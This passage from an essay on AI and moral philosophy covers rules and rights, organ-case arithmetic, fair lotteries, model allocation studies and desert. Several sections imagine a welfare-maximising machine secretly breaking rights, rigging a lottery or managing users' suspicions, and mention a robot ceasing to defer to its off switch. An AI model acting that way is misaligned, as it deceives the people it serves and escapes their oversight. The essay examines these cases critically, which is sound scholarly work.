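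Russell argues similarly that a finite machine in a very complicated world may do more good by following moral rules than by calculating the best course from scratch, much as a chess program wins more often with a catalogue of standard openings. But these comparisons also suggest that the rules would stop being useful once a machine could calculate well enough without them. A ship's computer can now do the almanac's calculations in an instant, and a chess program should abandon a stored opening once it can reliably find a better move.

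Hare gives rules a larger role in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted. He imagines an archangel who always knows which act would be best and has to bring up ordinary children. The children will often lack time and information and be tempted to deceive themselves in their own favour, so teaching them to calculate the best act every time would go badly. The archangel instead gives them general principles that, unlike rules of thumb, they can't break without "the greatest repugnance".

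Hare calls this everyday thinking level 1. The children also learn some level-2 thinking, which is critical and works directly from people's interests. They use it when their principles conflict, when a case is highly unusual, and above all when choosing which principles to pass on. When they choose principles, they weight each case by how likely it is to come up, so the fantastic examples philosophers invent count for almost nothing.

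People brought up this way will sometimes act wrongly by the archangel's standard, for example by refusing to let down a close friend on the rare occasion when doing so would be best. Hare accepts this because the same character leads them to do good on nearly every other occasion. He adds that the closer people come to being archangels, the more often they can safely depart from their principles, though most of us should be cautious. AI developers are trying to build something much closer to the archangel than to the children.

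Harsanyi, in the same collection, asks what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. An act utilitarian takes other people's behaviour as given and does whatever would then produce the most good, whereas a rule utilitarian follows the rule that would do the most good if all rule utilitarians followed it. In his example, 1,000 people support a measure, 800 will vote against it, and voting is a slight nuisance. Act-utilitarian supporters vote only if they expect exactly 800 other supporters to vote, because only then would one more vote decide the result. That is very unlikely, so most stay at home and the measure fails. Rule-utilitarian supporters compare all of them voting with none of them voting, so they all vote and the measure passes.

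Promises work in much the same way. Breaking one promise does little damage to trust, so an act utilitarian will break it for a slight gain. But if everybody knew that people broke promises for slight gains, they would be less willing to do work now for a payment promised later. Harsanyi concludes that a utilitarian society would recognise a network of rights and obligations that people could not infringe for immediate benefits, except perhaps in very rare cases. His procedure suits machines rather well, because a developer who installs the same decision rule in millions of copies of a machine really is choosing for all of them at once.

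### The organ case

In a standard test of these ideas, which *The Rights Objection* calls Transplant, five patients will soon die unless they get new organs. A healthy man who comes in for a routine check-up turns out to be a match for all five. Should the doctor kill him to save them? Russell answers that a policy of taking organs without permission would make life intolerably insecure for everyone, so a utilitarian wouldn't even consider it.

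It isn't obvious that a right not to be killed for one's organs would serve welfare. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), John Harris imagines two dying patients, Y and Z, who point out that they are as innocent as any healthy donor. They ask why bad luck with their organs should decide who dies, when elsewhere we think we should save as many people as possible. They argue that if doctors refuse them transplants, the doctors have killed them, and they propose a lottery to choose healthy donors at random.

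In a country of a million people where 50 die each year for lack of an organ, the lottery would kill 10 people a year and save 50 if each donor could save five patients. Each citizen's yearly risk of dying from the lottery or the lack of an organ would fall from 50 in a million to 10 in a million, so life would be more secure in that sense. Russell's answer therefore has to rely on how people would feel and behave. They might dread the lottery much more than liver failure, avoid hospitals, or damage their own organs to escape selection. In any actual country, these harms would probably be large enough to rule out the lottery. But people have got used to the risks of driving, and they might get used to the lottery too.

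The finite weight that Russell gives to people's distress at broken rules might also protect Chuck, but his right to life would then depend on how many people heard about the killing. Suppose each death lowers welfare by 1,000 units, so that killing Chuck to save five people gains 4,000. If a million people hear about it and lose 0.01 units each, their distress comes to 10,000 units, and the doctor should let him go home. If only 300,000 hear about it, their distress comes to 3,000 units, and the doctor should kill him.

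### How sure a machine would have to be

Rules also protect people from a machine's mistakes. Say that breaking a right gains 5 units if the machine has judged the case correctly, and costs 100 if it has not. With a probability p of being correct, its expected gain is

5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100

If breaking a right gains 5 units of welfare when the decision is correct and loses 100 when it is mistaken, the expected gain is positive only if the probability of being correct is greater than 100/105, or about 95.2 per cent. Breaking the right loses 5.5 units on average at 90 per cent confidence and gains 3.95 at 99 per cent. If a correct violation gains G and a mistaken one loses L, the threshold is L/(L + G). Making the loss ten times as large raises the threshold to about 99.5 per cent, but no finite loss can raise it to 100.

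A threshold still requires the machine to assess each case, so it isn't a firm rule. A firm rule is useful when the machine's confidence is unreliable. For example, a machine might be 97 per cent confident in each of 1,000 cases but right in only 900. It would expect to gain 1.85 units from each violation. In fact, the 900 correct violations would gain 4,500 units and the 100 mistakes would lose 10,000, for a net loss of 5,500. A flat ban would avoid that loss, and a welfarist who knew the machine's record would impose one.

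Now suppose the next model is right in 990 cases out of 1,000. Its violations would gain 4,950 units and lose 1,000, so the same welfarist would have reason to lift the ban. The letters are as private as before, and Chuck is no more willing to die. The people whom the ban protected have weaker rights only because the machine predicts outcomes better.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar worry about the off switch. He argued that a robot that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has nothing left to learn. Rohin Shah thinks this is a problem only if the robot's beliefs are wrong, because a robot with correct beliefs would know that people don't like dying. According to Shah, Russell's response is that the machine should never assign zero probability to any hypothesis.

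Neither answer protects rights much. The owner of the letters is at risk even when the machine is correct that opening them would raise total welfare. Keeping some probability on every hypothesis doesn't help either, since a machine can do that and still be 99.9 per cent confident, which is far above the threshold.

Hare's reasons for firm rules also apply less well to machines than to children. A machine needn't act under stress, and it may have no interests of its own that tempt it to make exceptions. But other people can still argue for exceptions that serve their own interests. If the machine will break a rule whenever it is given a good enough reason, people will invent one. A patient's relatives might forge records showing that Chuck is about to die anyway. They would gain nothing by lying if the rule had no exceptions, so such a rule remains useful for as long as people can deceive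 the machine, however well it reasons from the evidence it receives.

### Rule worship and collapse

Sometimes breaking a useful rule would do more good than harm, even counting all the effects on trust. A machine that can predict this and follows the rule anyway produces less welfare than it could have. J. J. C. Smart called this rule worship, because the rule was supposed to serve welfare. Russell seems to share the objection, since he sees little sense in building machines that follow moral rules when the consequences are highly undesirable for humanity. This makes it harder for him to protect Chuck by pointing to the effects of a general policy, because a single killing might not have those effects.

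A welfarist could instead try to improve the rule. "Never take organs without consent" might become "never take organs without consent, unless this would save five people and nobody would find out". But if one useful exception belongs in the rule, so does the next, and eventually the rule permits exactly those acts that a case-by-case calculation would recommend. Rule utilitarianism then becomes act utilitarianism, an objection known as the charge of collapse.

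Hare accepts that, in critical thinking, utilitarianism with rules of unlimited detail is practically equivalent to act utilitarianism. Everyday rules avoid this equivalence because they have to be simple enough for people to learn and apply. But a machine could store a million exceptions, so human limits are a weak reason to give it simple rules.

Harsanyi judges each rule on the assumption that everybody knows what it permits, so his defence doesn't depend on a limited memory. If an exception let hospitals kill people whenever they could conceal it, patients would know this and fear every hospital. That fear counts against the exception, even though the exception covers only killings that nobody discovers. Other exceptions can still be justified when everybody knows about them. For instance, most landowners would be happy to live under a rule that lets ambulances cross their fields, because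 they might need an ambulance themselves.

### Violations that nobody discovers

Harsanyi assumes publicity because anyone could, in principle, work out which rule is best. Ordinary people seldom do this, so they might know only the official rule while a machine follows another.

Suppose a hospital's machine kills Chuck in a way that looks like an allergic reaction, and his family agree to donate his organs. Nobody else feels less secure or is upset about a broken rule, and other patients still trust their doctors. The five recipients live, and the machine can count a gain of 4,000 units, less whatever Chuck's family suffer beyond what the recipients' families would have suffered if the five had died.

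Counting distress can even encourage the machine to hide what it does. In the first version of the letters case, opening the letters has a net gain of 4, after subtracting the owner's loss of 8. If half of that loss comes from finding out, reading the letters in secret avoids that half and raises the net gain to 8. Making Harriet liable for what Robbie does has the same drawback.

Hare answers that cheating people harms them even if they never find out, or are dead, because it frustrates their strong desire not to be cheated. His examples are a man who only pretends to help push a broken-down car, and a person who promises a dying parent to look after the children and then doesn't bother.

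Hare's answer works for a machine built to satisfy preferences, because preferences in Russell's sense are about what happens and not only about how it feels. The owner's wish for privacy counts even when the reading is secret, and so does the public's wish that hospitals not secretly kill people. If a million people each give that wish a weight of 0.01, it outweighs the gain from killing Chuck. But the answer isn't available to a welfarist who measures welfare by pleasure, or to a designer who has adopted Dworkin's filter, which excludes external preferences such as the public's wish.

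Hare says that his desire not to be cheated is stronger because his upbringing gave him a sense of justice, which he thinks utilitarian educators were wise to instil. But they instilled it because it was useful. If a machine concluded that people would be better off caring less about secret violations, it would have the same kind of reason to encourage them to care less.

### Government House utilitarianism

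Sen and Williams ask where the two levels of thinking would exist in real life. The same person might follow firm rules most of the time and reconsider them in what Hare calls a cool hour, but it isn't clear that people could keep their horror of breaking promises while remembering that the horror is only a means of promoting welfare. A machine may have less trouble with this, since it can obey a rule without feeling horror. But it can also reconsider its rules before every decision, which brings back the case-by-case calculation that the rules were meant to prevent.

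Alternatively, different people could do the two kinds of thinking. An informed few would choose the rules, and everyone else would follow them. Sen and Williams call this "Government House utilitarianism", a name that recalls the residences of colonial governors. They note that some past utilitarians recommended such arrangements and even took part in them, but think that few people would welcome them now.

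A capable machine could easily end up in the position of a colonial governor. It might teach its users to keep their promises and respect one another's privacy, while making exceptions to those rules without telling them. It could do this with perfect goodwill and far better information than any colonial official had.

Getting that information also has drawbacks. Sen and Williams complain that utilitarians often write as if facts about everyone's preferences were already available, when in practice institutions have to collect them. To find the rare cases in which breaking a right would raise welfare, a machine would have to watch people closely all the time. It could hardly know that opening the private letters would do more good than harm unless it already had a fair idea of what was in them.

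A welfarist can also object that secret rulers tend to abuse their power and that nobody can correct mistakes they don't know about. These are good objections to human governors, but they are weaker against an impartial machine that makes very few mistakes. Someone who thinks people are entitled to know the rules they live under would still object to the machine's secrecy, but the two-level view can recognise that entitlement only if it serves welfare.

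### A policy of secret exceptions

Defenders of the two-level view can best reply that making secret exceptions is itself a policy, and a harmful one. Harsanyi's remark that anyone could work out the best rule is fairly realistic here, though it sounds fanciful as a description of ordinary people. People who know that a machine maximises welfare case by case can infer, without catching it, that it will break rules whenever doing so would increase welfare and go undetected. Once they suspect this, every unexpected death in hospital will look sinister, even if the cause was natural.

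Suppose 10 million people use a machine that has 1,000 opportunities a year to gain 5 units of welfare by secretly violating someone's rights. Taking them all would gain 5,000 units a year. But if suspicion leads each user to hide information or skip a medical appointment, and each loses 0.001 units a year as a result, the total loss is 10,000 units. Total welfare would be higher if the machine never violated rights and outsiders could check that it didn't, perhaps with the help of published rules like those some developers release for their models.

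A machine that considered each violation separately could miss this. One more violation adds almost nothing to existing suspicion, so each could look worthwhile even though the policy as a whole does more harm than good. The reply therefore depends on choosing a policy, as Harsanyi recommends, and the developer is in a good position to do that before releasing the machine.

The need for trust remains a reason to respect rights as machines become more reliable. It may become a stronger reason, because people have more cause to suspect a machine that is clever enough to hide what it does. Under the confidence threshold, a right weakens as the machine improves, but the need for trust could more than offset that.

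How much protection people get still depends on the size of the gains and losses. Ten secret killings a year, each with a net gain of 4,000 units of welfare, would add 40,000 units. To outweigh this, suspicion would have to lower the welfare of each of the 10 million users by more than 0.004 units. That is quite likely, since people would fear murder more than snooping. But if a machine had enough influence over what people believe, calming their suspicions might reduce total welfare less than giving up the killings would.

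Under ordinary conditions, the two-level view can recover much of what people expect from a right. The doctor sends Chuck home, the letters stay closed, and neither decision requires a new calculation. But the view can't support the judgement that a successful secret killing makes things worse. If the machine killed Chuck and nobody ever suspected, a welfarist who adds up welfare would have to call the result better than if Chuck had gone home, even while condemning the policy that led to it.

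On the two-level view, Chuck's protection also rests on other people's interests. Suppose he and the five patients are alone on a polar expedition with a medical machine, and everyone at home believes they are already dead. A defender of the view can say that the machine should still spare him, because nobody would join expeditions if machines were built to kill in such cases. That may be true, but it makes his right to life a way of reassuring future explorers. Asked why the machine shouldn't kill him, Chuck would probably start with the fact that it is his life.

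## Fair chances and competing claims

Chuck's organs are his own, so the five patients have no claim to them that could compete with his. But many ordinary decisions concern things that nobody owns yet and several people need. Suppose an AI system that schedules hospital appointments has one left this week. Two patients, Nora and Tom, need it equally and have waited equally long. One of them has to go without, but if the system simply books Tom, Nora can complain that she never had a chance. Her complaint is about how the hospital treated her rather than about the unequal outcome, since a coin toss would have ended just as unequally.

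### Diamond's objection

Say a patient's utility is 10 with the appointment and 4 without it. Harsanyi's rule with equal weights gives these totals:

- Tom gets it outright: 4 + 10 = 14.
- A fair coin decides: each patient expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the total is again 14.

Diamond objected in 1967 that tossing the coin is better because it gives both people a fair chance. He therefore rejected Harsanyi's second assumption, about the moral ranking. Harsanyi stood by it because he thought social decisions have to follow the same rules of rational choice as personal ones.

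A more egalitarian way of combining utilities doesn't help if it scores only final outcomes. Whoever wins, the product of the patients' utilities is 40 and the worst-off patient's utility is 4, so a toss can't improve either score.

We could instead apply the egalitarian rule to expected utilities. Booking Tom outright gives Nora an expected utility of 4 and Tom 10, while tossing a coin gives each of them 7. The toss raises the product from 40 to 49 and the lowest utility from 4 to 7, so it ranks higher under the rule, which uses only utilities. But once the coin lands in Tom's favour, the expected utilities are 4 and 10 again, and another toss would bring them both back to 7. The system would keep tossing and never book anybody. To stop, it has to take into account that Nora has already had her chance, which is not part of either patient's remaining prospects.

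### Claims and strong preferences

John Broome's theory of fairness explains why the toss is fairer. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, sets out the theory and argues that most critics have misread it. Broome uses "claim" for one kind of reason to give someone a thing, namely a duty owed to that particular person. On his theory, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength.

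A claim can come from need, a right or a debt of gratitude, among other things, but wanting something badly isn't enough. In Piller's example, if you need an onion for dinner, you might have a claim on a neighbour you have helped, but not on everyone who owns an onion. A healthy traveller who would like a check-up before a holiday may want the appointment more than Nora does, but the hospital has no duty to let him compete with her for it. A patient who has grown used to pain and hardly asks for help may have as strong a claim as anyone.

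Broome treats fairness as purely comparative. If Nora and Tom have equal claims and neither gets the appointment, the hospital has been perfectly fair but has wasted an appointment. Broome therefore adds a separate requirement, outside fairness, that claims should be satisfied, and the benefit of seeing one patient will normally justify some unfairness. Tossing a coin is less fair than giving the appointment to neither, because the patients have equal chances but end up with unequal results. Booking Tom outright is less fair still, because even their chances are unequal.

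Some critics take Broome to mean that a half chance of getting a good is a kind of half share of it, which would be little consolation to the person who loses. Piller replies that the argument doesn't depend on this, because giving people equal chances is one way of treating them equally, whether or not a chance is worth anything after the outcome is decided.

Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. In *Fairness versus doing the most good*, Broome (1994) finds the same conflict in medical rationing. As Piller points out, the theory is still consequentialist, since fairness is one good among others. But it isn't welfarist, unless unfair treatment lowers a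 person's welfare.

### When one patient gains slightly more

Now suppose the appointment would raise Tom's utility by 6.1 and Nora's by 6. The total is 14.1 if Tom gets it, 14 if Nora does, and 14.05 on average if they toss a coin. A system that adds utilities will book Tom every time, even though the difference is probably smaller than its own errors in predicting utilities. When the gains were exactly equal, it could have broken the tie by picking the lower patient number without reducing the total.

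Broome's recommendation depends on why Tom gains more. If he is slightly more ill, his claim is slightly stronger. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) describes Broome's proposal for such cases as a weighted lottery, in which people's relative chances match the relative strength of their claims. If strength is proportional to the gain, Tom should have a 50.4 per cent chance and Nora 49.6 per cent. But if Tom is no more ill than Nora and merely hates waiting, their claims are equal and their chances should be too. The utilities are the same in both cases, so a formally welfarist system has to treat them alike.

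Weighted lotteries look much worse when claims are very unequal. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines that one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save a little finger. If a life is about a thousand times as important, a weighted lottery gives the second person about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine, and Hooker sees no reason to take that risk. Piller answers that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a lottery here, because fairness depends on who gets the medicine as well as on the odds, and passing over a strong claim is more unfair than passing over a weak one.

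We can roughly quantify this answer by supposing that the unfairness of passing over a claim equals its strength. With claims of 1,000 and 1, giving the medicine straight to the stronger claimant produces 1 unit of unfairness. A weighted lottery roughly doubles the unfairness of the result, to about 2 units on average, because it occasionally passes over the claim of 1,000, and it gives the weaker claimant only a tiny chance. With claims of 6.1 and 6, the lottery raises the unfairness of the result by less than 1 per cent, a small increase in exchange for giving Nora nearly an even chance.

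### Welfarist reasons for tossing a coin

Lotteries have benefits that any welfarist can count. A draw avoids the risk that a receptionist, or a model trained on receptionists' decisions, will favour patients who sound educated. The loser of a draw also has less reason to resent the winner or the hospital. Over thousands of appointments, these benefits could easily exceed the 0.05 units lost on average by tossing a coin between Nora and Tom, so a welfarist could instruct the system to hold a draw whenever the gains are close.

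But resentment depends on what people believe. Suppose each patient gains 0.5 units from thinking that the draw was fair. An honest draw then has an expected total of 15.05. If the system draws numbers privately until Tom wins, and shows the patients only the last draw, the total is 15.1, so the fake lottery is better unless somebody finds out.

A preference-satisfaction target can count patients' wish for a real chance even if nobody discovers that the toss was rigged, just as it counts the letter owner's wish for privacy. But if neither Nora, who is a fatalist, nor Tom minds how the hospital decides, then under that target the toss adds nothing and the system should book Tom. Nora still has her claim despite her fatalism, as does the patient who is used to pain.

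### Putting the chance into the outcome

Another reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Nora goes without after a fair toss" and "Nora goes without because the system picked Tom" are different outcomes, and perhaps the second is worse for her. Broome himself took this approach in *Weighing Goods*, where he treated unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it.

Let *h* be the welfare Nora loses if the system passes her over without giving her a chance. Booking Tom now gives a total of 14.1 − *h*, and the toss still gives 14.05, so the toss is better if *h* is more than 0.05. In general, if Tom's gain exceeds Nora's by *d*, the toss is better whenever

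*h* > *d*/2.

With *h* = 1, the system tosses a coin if Tom stands to gain up to 2 units more than Nora, and books him if the difference is larger. This policy is sensible and follows from adding up welfare, so Harsanyi's rule seems to survive Diamond's objection.

Whether welfarism is still useful here depends on what *h* measures. If it measures Nora's distress or her frustrated preference, it is an ordinary part of her welfare, but it may be zero if she is a fatalist. If *h* stays at 1 even when she neither knows nor cares, fair treatment must itself be part of a good life, which an objective list theory could hold while remaining welfarist. However, the traveller who wanted a check-up suffers no such harm when the system passes him over, because he had no claim that competed with Nora's. The designer therefore has to decide who has which claims before working out anyone's welfare, and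 so sets *h* using a judgement about fairness that was not derived from welfare.

We could do the same with other moral complaints. A broken promise could count as a harm to the person it was made to, and reading private letters as a harm to their owner, whatever either feels. Welfarism would then exclude only victimless wrongs. This is still a substantive claim, but it gives no reason to doubt that promises and privacy matter apart from how people feel or what they want.

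Redescription also makes utilities harder to construct. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method requires people to rank lotteries over outcomes, including lotteries that make a single outcome certain. If "getting the appointment by a half chance" is an outcome, people have to rank a lottery that makes it certain, but nobody can be certain of getting something by a half chance.

### Diagnosis and sentencing

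A procedure can matter even when nobody is competing for anything. Tasioulas compares using AI to diagnose cancer with using it to sentence criminals. In diagnosis, accuracy may be all-important, and it hardly matters whether a person or a machine produces the answer. In sentencing, he thinks something valuable would be lost by using a robot judge, even if its sentences were less biased than a human judge's. He regards the reciprocal relationship between fellow citizens as central to the rule of law, and a machine has no part in that relationship. People also can't hold a machine accountable as they could a human judge, and it may be unable to give defendants reasons they can understand.

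This is mostly an appeal to intuition, and some defendants would choose the less biased judge. A welfarist might also attribute the intuition to the damage robot judges could do to public trust. Still, the importance of getting the answer right doesn't easily explain the contrast, since a wrong diagnosis can be at least as harmful as a wrong sentence.

Equal chances don't make sentencing fair either. If two people commit the same crime in the same circumstances and one happens to get a harsher judge, both may have had the same chance of a lenient one, but the courts could have treated them alike because short sentences aren't in limited supply. Broome's argument for lotteries applies only when not everyone's claim can be satisfied. Tasioulas would accept some variation between judges, because competing values may leave several sentences equally defensible, but he doesn't suggest that chance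 makes the variation fair.

Scheduling appointments is like diagnosis in that it requires finding out how ill Nora is. It is also like sentencing, because she should get a reason she can understand for why Tom goes first. A draw gives her a fairly good one, since "You needed it equally and there was only one place" is easier to accept than a predicted total of 14.1 against 14.

### How language models divide goods

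A hospital might ask a language model who should get the appointment instead of programming a rule for combining utilities. Researchers have tested how such models divide resources, but not all of these tests show how the models treat claims.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-4o, ten problems about dividing goods and sometimes money, and ran each problem 100 times. The models tended to maximise total value unless the instructions asked for fairness. Even when asked for the fairest division, they rarely minimised inequality, though people often did. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently favoured equal divisions when they could choose from a list, so part of the difficulty may have been working out an equal division themselves. In some problems, both people and models threw away an item of little value so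 that nobody would envy anyone else, a mild version of leaving the appointment empty.

More recent models can be stricter about fairness than people. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, compared each model's 1,500 answers with those of 150 people who had judged their own share of a pirates' treasure. In one example, a pirate gets items worth $73 to them from a treasure worth $236, of which an equal quarter would be $59. Models were much more likely than people to call a division fair when no pirate would rather have another's share, and their approval fell sharply when a division met only a weaker standard. Depending on the model, 55 to 67 per cent of answers matched the corresponding person's. Neither this experiment nor Hosseini and Khanna's varied need or effort, so they can't show whether a model distinguishes a claim from a strong wish.

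Experiments on kidney transplants come closer to Nora and Tom's situation. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, presented 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. When flipping a coin was an option, models rarely chose it, and people chose it significantly more often. Models were also more uniform when they had to choose a patient. About 17 per cent of people's choices went to the less popular patient, compared with between 0.2 and 6 per cent of each model's. If every hospital used the same model, the same kind of patient would lose nearly every time. Varied human decisions would give that patient some chance, but it would depend on who made the decision, as a defendant's chance of a light sentence can depend on the judge.

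A year later, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) reported almost the opposite. Across 19 model configurations, models chose to decide randomly in 82.6 per cent of trials, and in about 64 per cent when each question came in a separate conversation. The wording of the option doesn't explain the change. In a follow-up with five models, 73.5 per cent of answers favoured a random choice when the option was "flip a coin", and 79.3 per cent did when it was "decide randomly".

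Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the patients. In their study, the two patients differed only in a past unhealthy habit, which most people counted against the patient who had it but most models did not. In the earlier study, the patients differed in things such as age that a model could treat as good reasons to prefer one of them. Newer models may also explain part of the difference. Together, the results look less like Broome's weighted lottery than like a simpler alternative that Piller mentions, which is to satisfy the stronger claim and treat people equally only when their claims are equal. Under that rule, Nora loses her chance as soon as a model treats anything as a good reason to put Tom first.

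Training on human decisions can make models flip a coin more often, but not reliably in the right cases. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin rather than pick a patient. The models then began to flip coins too, but in more than 60 per cent of the cases where they did, the person had picked a patient. They also picked a patient in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

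## Desert and personal responsibility

A coin toss seemed fair for Nora and Tom because neither had the better claim to the appointment. Kagan (2005), in *The Geometry of Desert*, gives an example where past conduct breaks such a tie. A factory explosion has left two workers, Amos and Boris, in equal pain, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If neither is to blame, we should toss a coin. But if Boris caused the explosion by forgetting to turn off a sparking mechanism, most of us would rather give the dose to Amos.

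Suppose the painkiller raises whoever gets it from 2 units of welfare to 6. With Amos listed first, the possible outcomes are (6, 2) and (2, 6), whether or not Boris caused the explosion. A utility profile lists each person's welfare but not what they did beforehand. A rule that uses only the profile and treats everyone alike must rank these outcomes equally, so Boris's negligence can't break the tie.

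### Giving people what they deserve

Desert is what a person merits because of conduct or character. Say Ruth nursed her neighbours through an epidemic while Leo sold them fake medicine. Each now has 6 units of welfare, but Ruth deserves 10 and Leo deserves 2. If we move 4 units from Leo to Ruth, the total stays at 12 and both have what they deserve.

With Ruth's welfare listed first, sum-ranking treats (6, 6) and (10, 2) as equally good. Rules that favour the worst-off or multiply utilities rank (6, 6) higher. The outcome (2, 10) gives each person what the other deserves, but no impartial rule for combining welfare levels can rank it below (10, 2). Only an impure welfarist, who lets desert affect the value of welfare, can do that.

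In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross made a similar comparison on a larger scale, between two worlds with the same amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the other the reverse is true. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first world much better. He counted happiness in proportion to merit as a good in itself, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* notes that he was often unclear about whether it was a good or a duty.

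A hedonist might reply that we prefer the first world because people there would learn that virtue is rewarded, and behave better. That may explain part of the preference. But Ross gives both worlds the same total pleasure and pain, so the hedonist must still call them equally good.

### Putting desert into the sum

In *Adjusting utility for justice*, Feldman (2012) tries to make room for desert without giving up consequentialism. In response to the complaint that utilitarians ignore justice, he makes the value of a pleasure depend on how far the person who gets it deserves it. *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* (2009) points out that this is ambiguous. Welfare could be worth more when a more deserving person gets it, value could depend on how closely people's welfare fits their desert, or both could be true to some extent.

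The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives a simple formula for each idea. Write w for a person's welfare and d for the welfare they deserve. The first formula values that person's life at w × d, and the second at w − |w − d|, which subtracts the gap between what they have and what they deserve. Adding up the values for Ruth and Leo gives:

| Ruth's and Leo's welfare | Total of w × d | Total of w − \|w − d\| |
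|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 72 | 4 |
| (10, 2) | 104 | 12 |
| (12, 0) | 120 | 8 |
| (2, 10) | 40 | −4 |

Both formulas rank (10, 2) above (6, 6) and (2, 10). But the multiplying formula ranks (12, 0) above all three, so applying it would mean continuing to take welfare from Leo after he had less than even he deserves.

The fit formula stops at (10, 2), but it has faults of its own. Once Ruth has 10 units, giving her another 90 without taking any from others adds nothing to the score. Some inequalities between equally deserving people also make no difference to the score. If Ruth and Leo both deserved 10 and had 12 units between them, (6, 6) and (10, 2) would each score 4. The philosopher Eric Carlson argues that equal shares should be best in such a case.

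Feldman hoped that adjusting for desert would also solve the organ case. But if Chuck and the five patients all deserve to live, the fit formula strengthens the case for killing him. Suppose a life is worth 1,000 units and each of the six deserves 1,000. Sparing Chuck scores 1,000 − 5,000 = −4,000, and killing him scores 5,000 − 1,000 = 4,000. The difference is 8,000, twice what it was when we simply added up welfare. To protect him, we would have to say that he deserves to keep his own organs, which is a claim about ownership.

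### Kagan's mountains

Kagan draws a graph for each person that shows how good each level of welfare would be from the standpoint of desert alone. The graph is shaped like a mountain, with its peak at the level the person deserves. The value falls on either side because someone can have too much as well as too little.

The two sides needn't be equally steep. Kagan thinks that if someone has to get less than they deserve, it is better that a sinner does than a saint, and that if someone has to get more, it is better that the saint does. Suppose that value falls by 3 for each unit Ruth gets below her peak and by 1 for each unit above it, while for Leo it falls by 1 for each unit below his peak and by 3 for each unit above. With 10 units to share, the best division is (10, 0), so Leo bears the whole shortage. With 14 units, it is (12, 2), so Ruth gets the whole surplus.

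Kagan finds it more plausible that each further step away from the peak does more damage than the last. If the losses grow with the square of the distance, the best division of 10 units becomes (9.5, 0.5). Leo still falls short by more than Ruth does, but he no longer bears the entire loss.

So far, we could work out how well Ruth's welfare fits her desert without looking at Leo's. But suppose Leo has 12 units of welfare and we can't change that. Ruth has the 10 units she deserves, yet it seems wrong that she is worse off than he is. On a traditional view, their welfare should be in the same ratio as their desert, so Ruth, who deserves five times as much as Leo, should have 60 units.

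Kagan rejects the ratio view because it breaks down when someone deserves to suffer. If Leo deserved −10 and had −5, and Ruth deserved 20, the ratio would put her at 10. She would get less than she deserved because he had suffered less than he deserved. Kagan proposes instead that both people should be equally far below the top of their mountains, and on the same side. In the original example, Leo at 12 is 10 units past his peak, which lowers the value by 30 units. For Ruth's value to fall by the same amount, she would have to be 30 units past her peak, at 40.

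Comparisons also matter in sentencing. In *Desert*, Hurka (2014) supposes that any sentence between one and two years might be equally suitable for a crime. If one judge gives a year and another gives two, neither offender is punished more than they deserve, but the courts have still treated similar offenders differently. Hurka takes this as a reason for uniform sentences. The same concern about unequal treatment can even be a reason to reduce what one person gets when nobody else benefits, which some philosophers find unacceptable.

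People can deserve things other than a level of welfare. As Hurka points out, courts measure punishment in years of prison and don't adjust it for how unpleasant a particular offender finds it. A machine that tried to inflict equal losses of utility would give longer sentences to people who didn't much mind prison. People can also deserve things that don't benefit them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you deserve an apology from a neighbour who accidentally tore up some of your plants, even if you don't care about your garden or your neighbour and the apology wouldn't improve your life.

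### Choices and luck

People can be responsible for a loss without deserving it. Somebody who can afford a bet and loses it has done nothing wrong, but most people would say the loss is theirs to bear. Conversely, diners who fall ill from a restaurant's spoiled food deserve compensation, although they aren't responsible for their illness. Responsibility for choices therefore needs to be treated separately from desert.

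Dworkin discussed personal responsibility in two papers on equality in 1981. He distinguished option luck, the outcome of a gamble someone chose to take, from brute luck, such as being born blind. He also described a man named Louis who has as much welfare as everyone else and then deliberately acquires expensive tastes. If society is committed to equal welfare, everyone else must pay to bring him back up to their level.

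Suppose a machine divides £50,000 a day among 1,000 people so that all of them are equally satisfied. At first, each person gets 1 unit of satisfaction from every pound, so everybody has £50 and 50 units. Then Louis teaches himself to enjoy only rare wines and fine restaurants, and needs £4 for each unit. To equalise satisfaction again, the machine must bring everyone to

50,000 / (999 + 4) ≈ 49.85 units.

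Louis now gets about £199 a day, and everyone else gives up about 15 pence. With the machine's transfers, his satisfaction hardly falls, whereas it would have fallen to 12.5 units if he had paid for his new tastes out of his original £50. In a population of millions he would barely notice the drop, and anyone who thought refined tastes made for a better life would have good reason to copy him.

Maximising total satisfaction has the opposite result. Louis gets nothing, because a pound produces four times as much satisfaction for anyone else. That might discourage people from acquiring expensive tastes, but somebody who needs £4 for each unit of satisfaction because of an illness would also get nothing, which is even harsher than what happened to the disabled person in Sen's example. Since the ill person's numbers are the same as Louis's, equalising satisfaction helps both of them and maximising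 the total helps neither. Most people would want to help only the ill person.

Dworkin would equalise people's resources, which for him include their health and abilities, and let them decide how to live. Louis keeps his £50 and pays for his own wine. The ill person gets extra money, and the amount depends on how much insurance people would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of illness. A machine could apply this scheme without finding out how Louis came by his tastes.

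In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989), the philosopher Richard Arneson kept welfare as the measure but argued for equalising people's opportunities for it. People should face equally good sets of options, after allowing for differences in their ability to recognise and use them. On this view, Louis has no grounds for complaint if he had as good a chance of a satisfying life as anyone else and knowingly gave it up.

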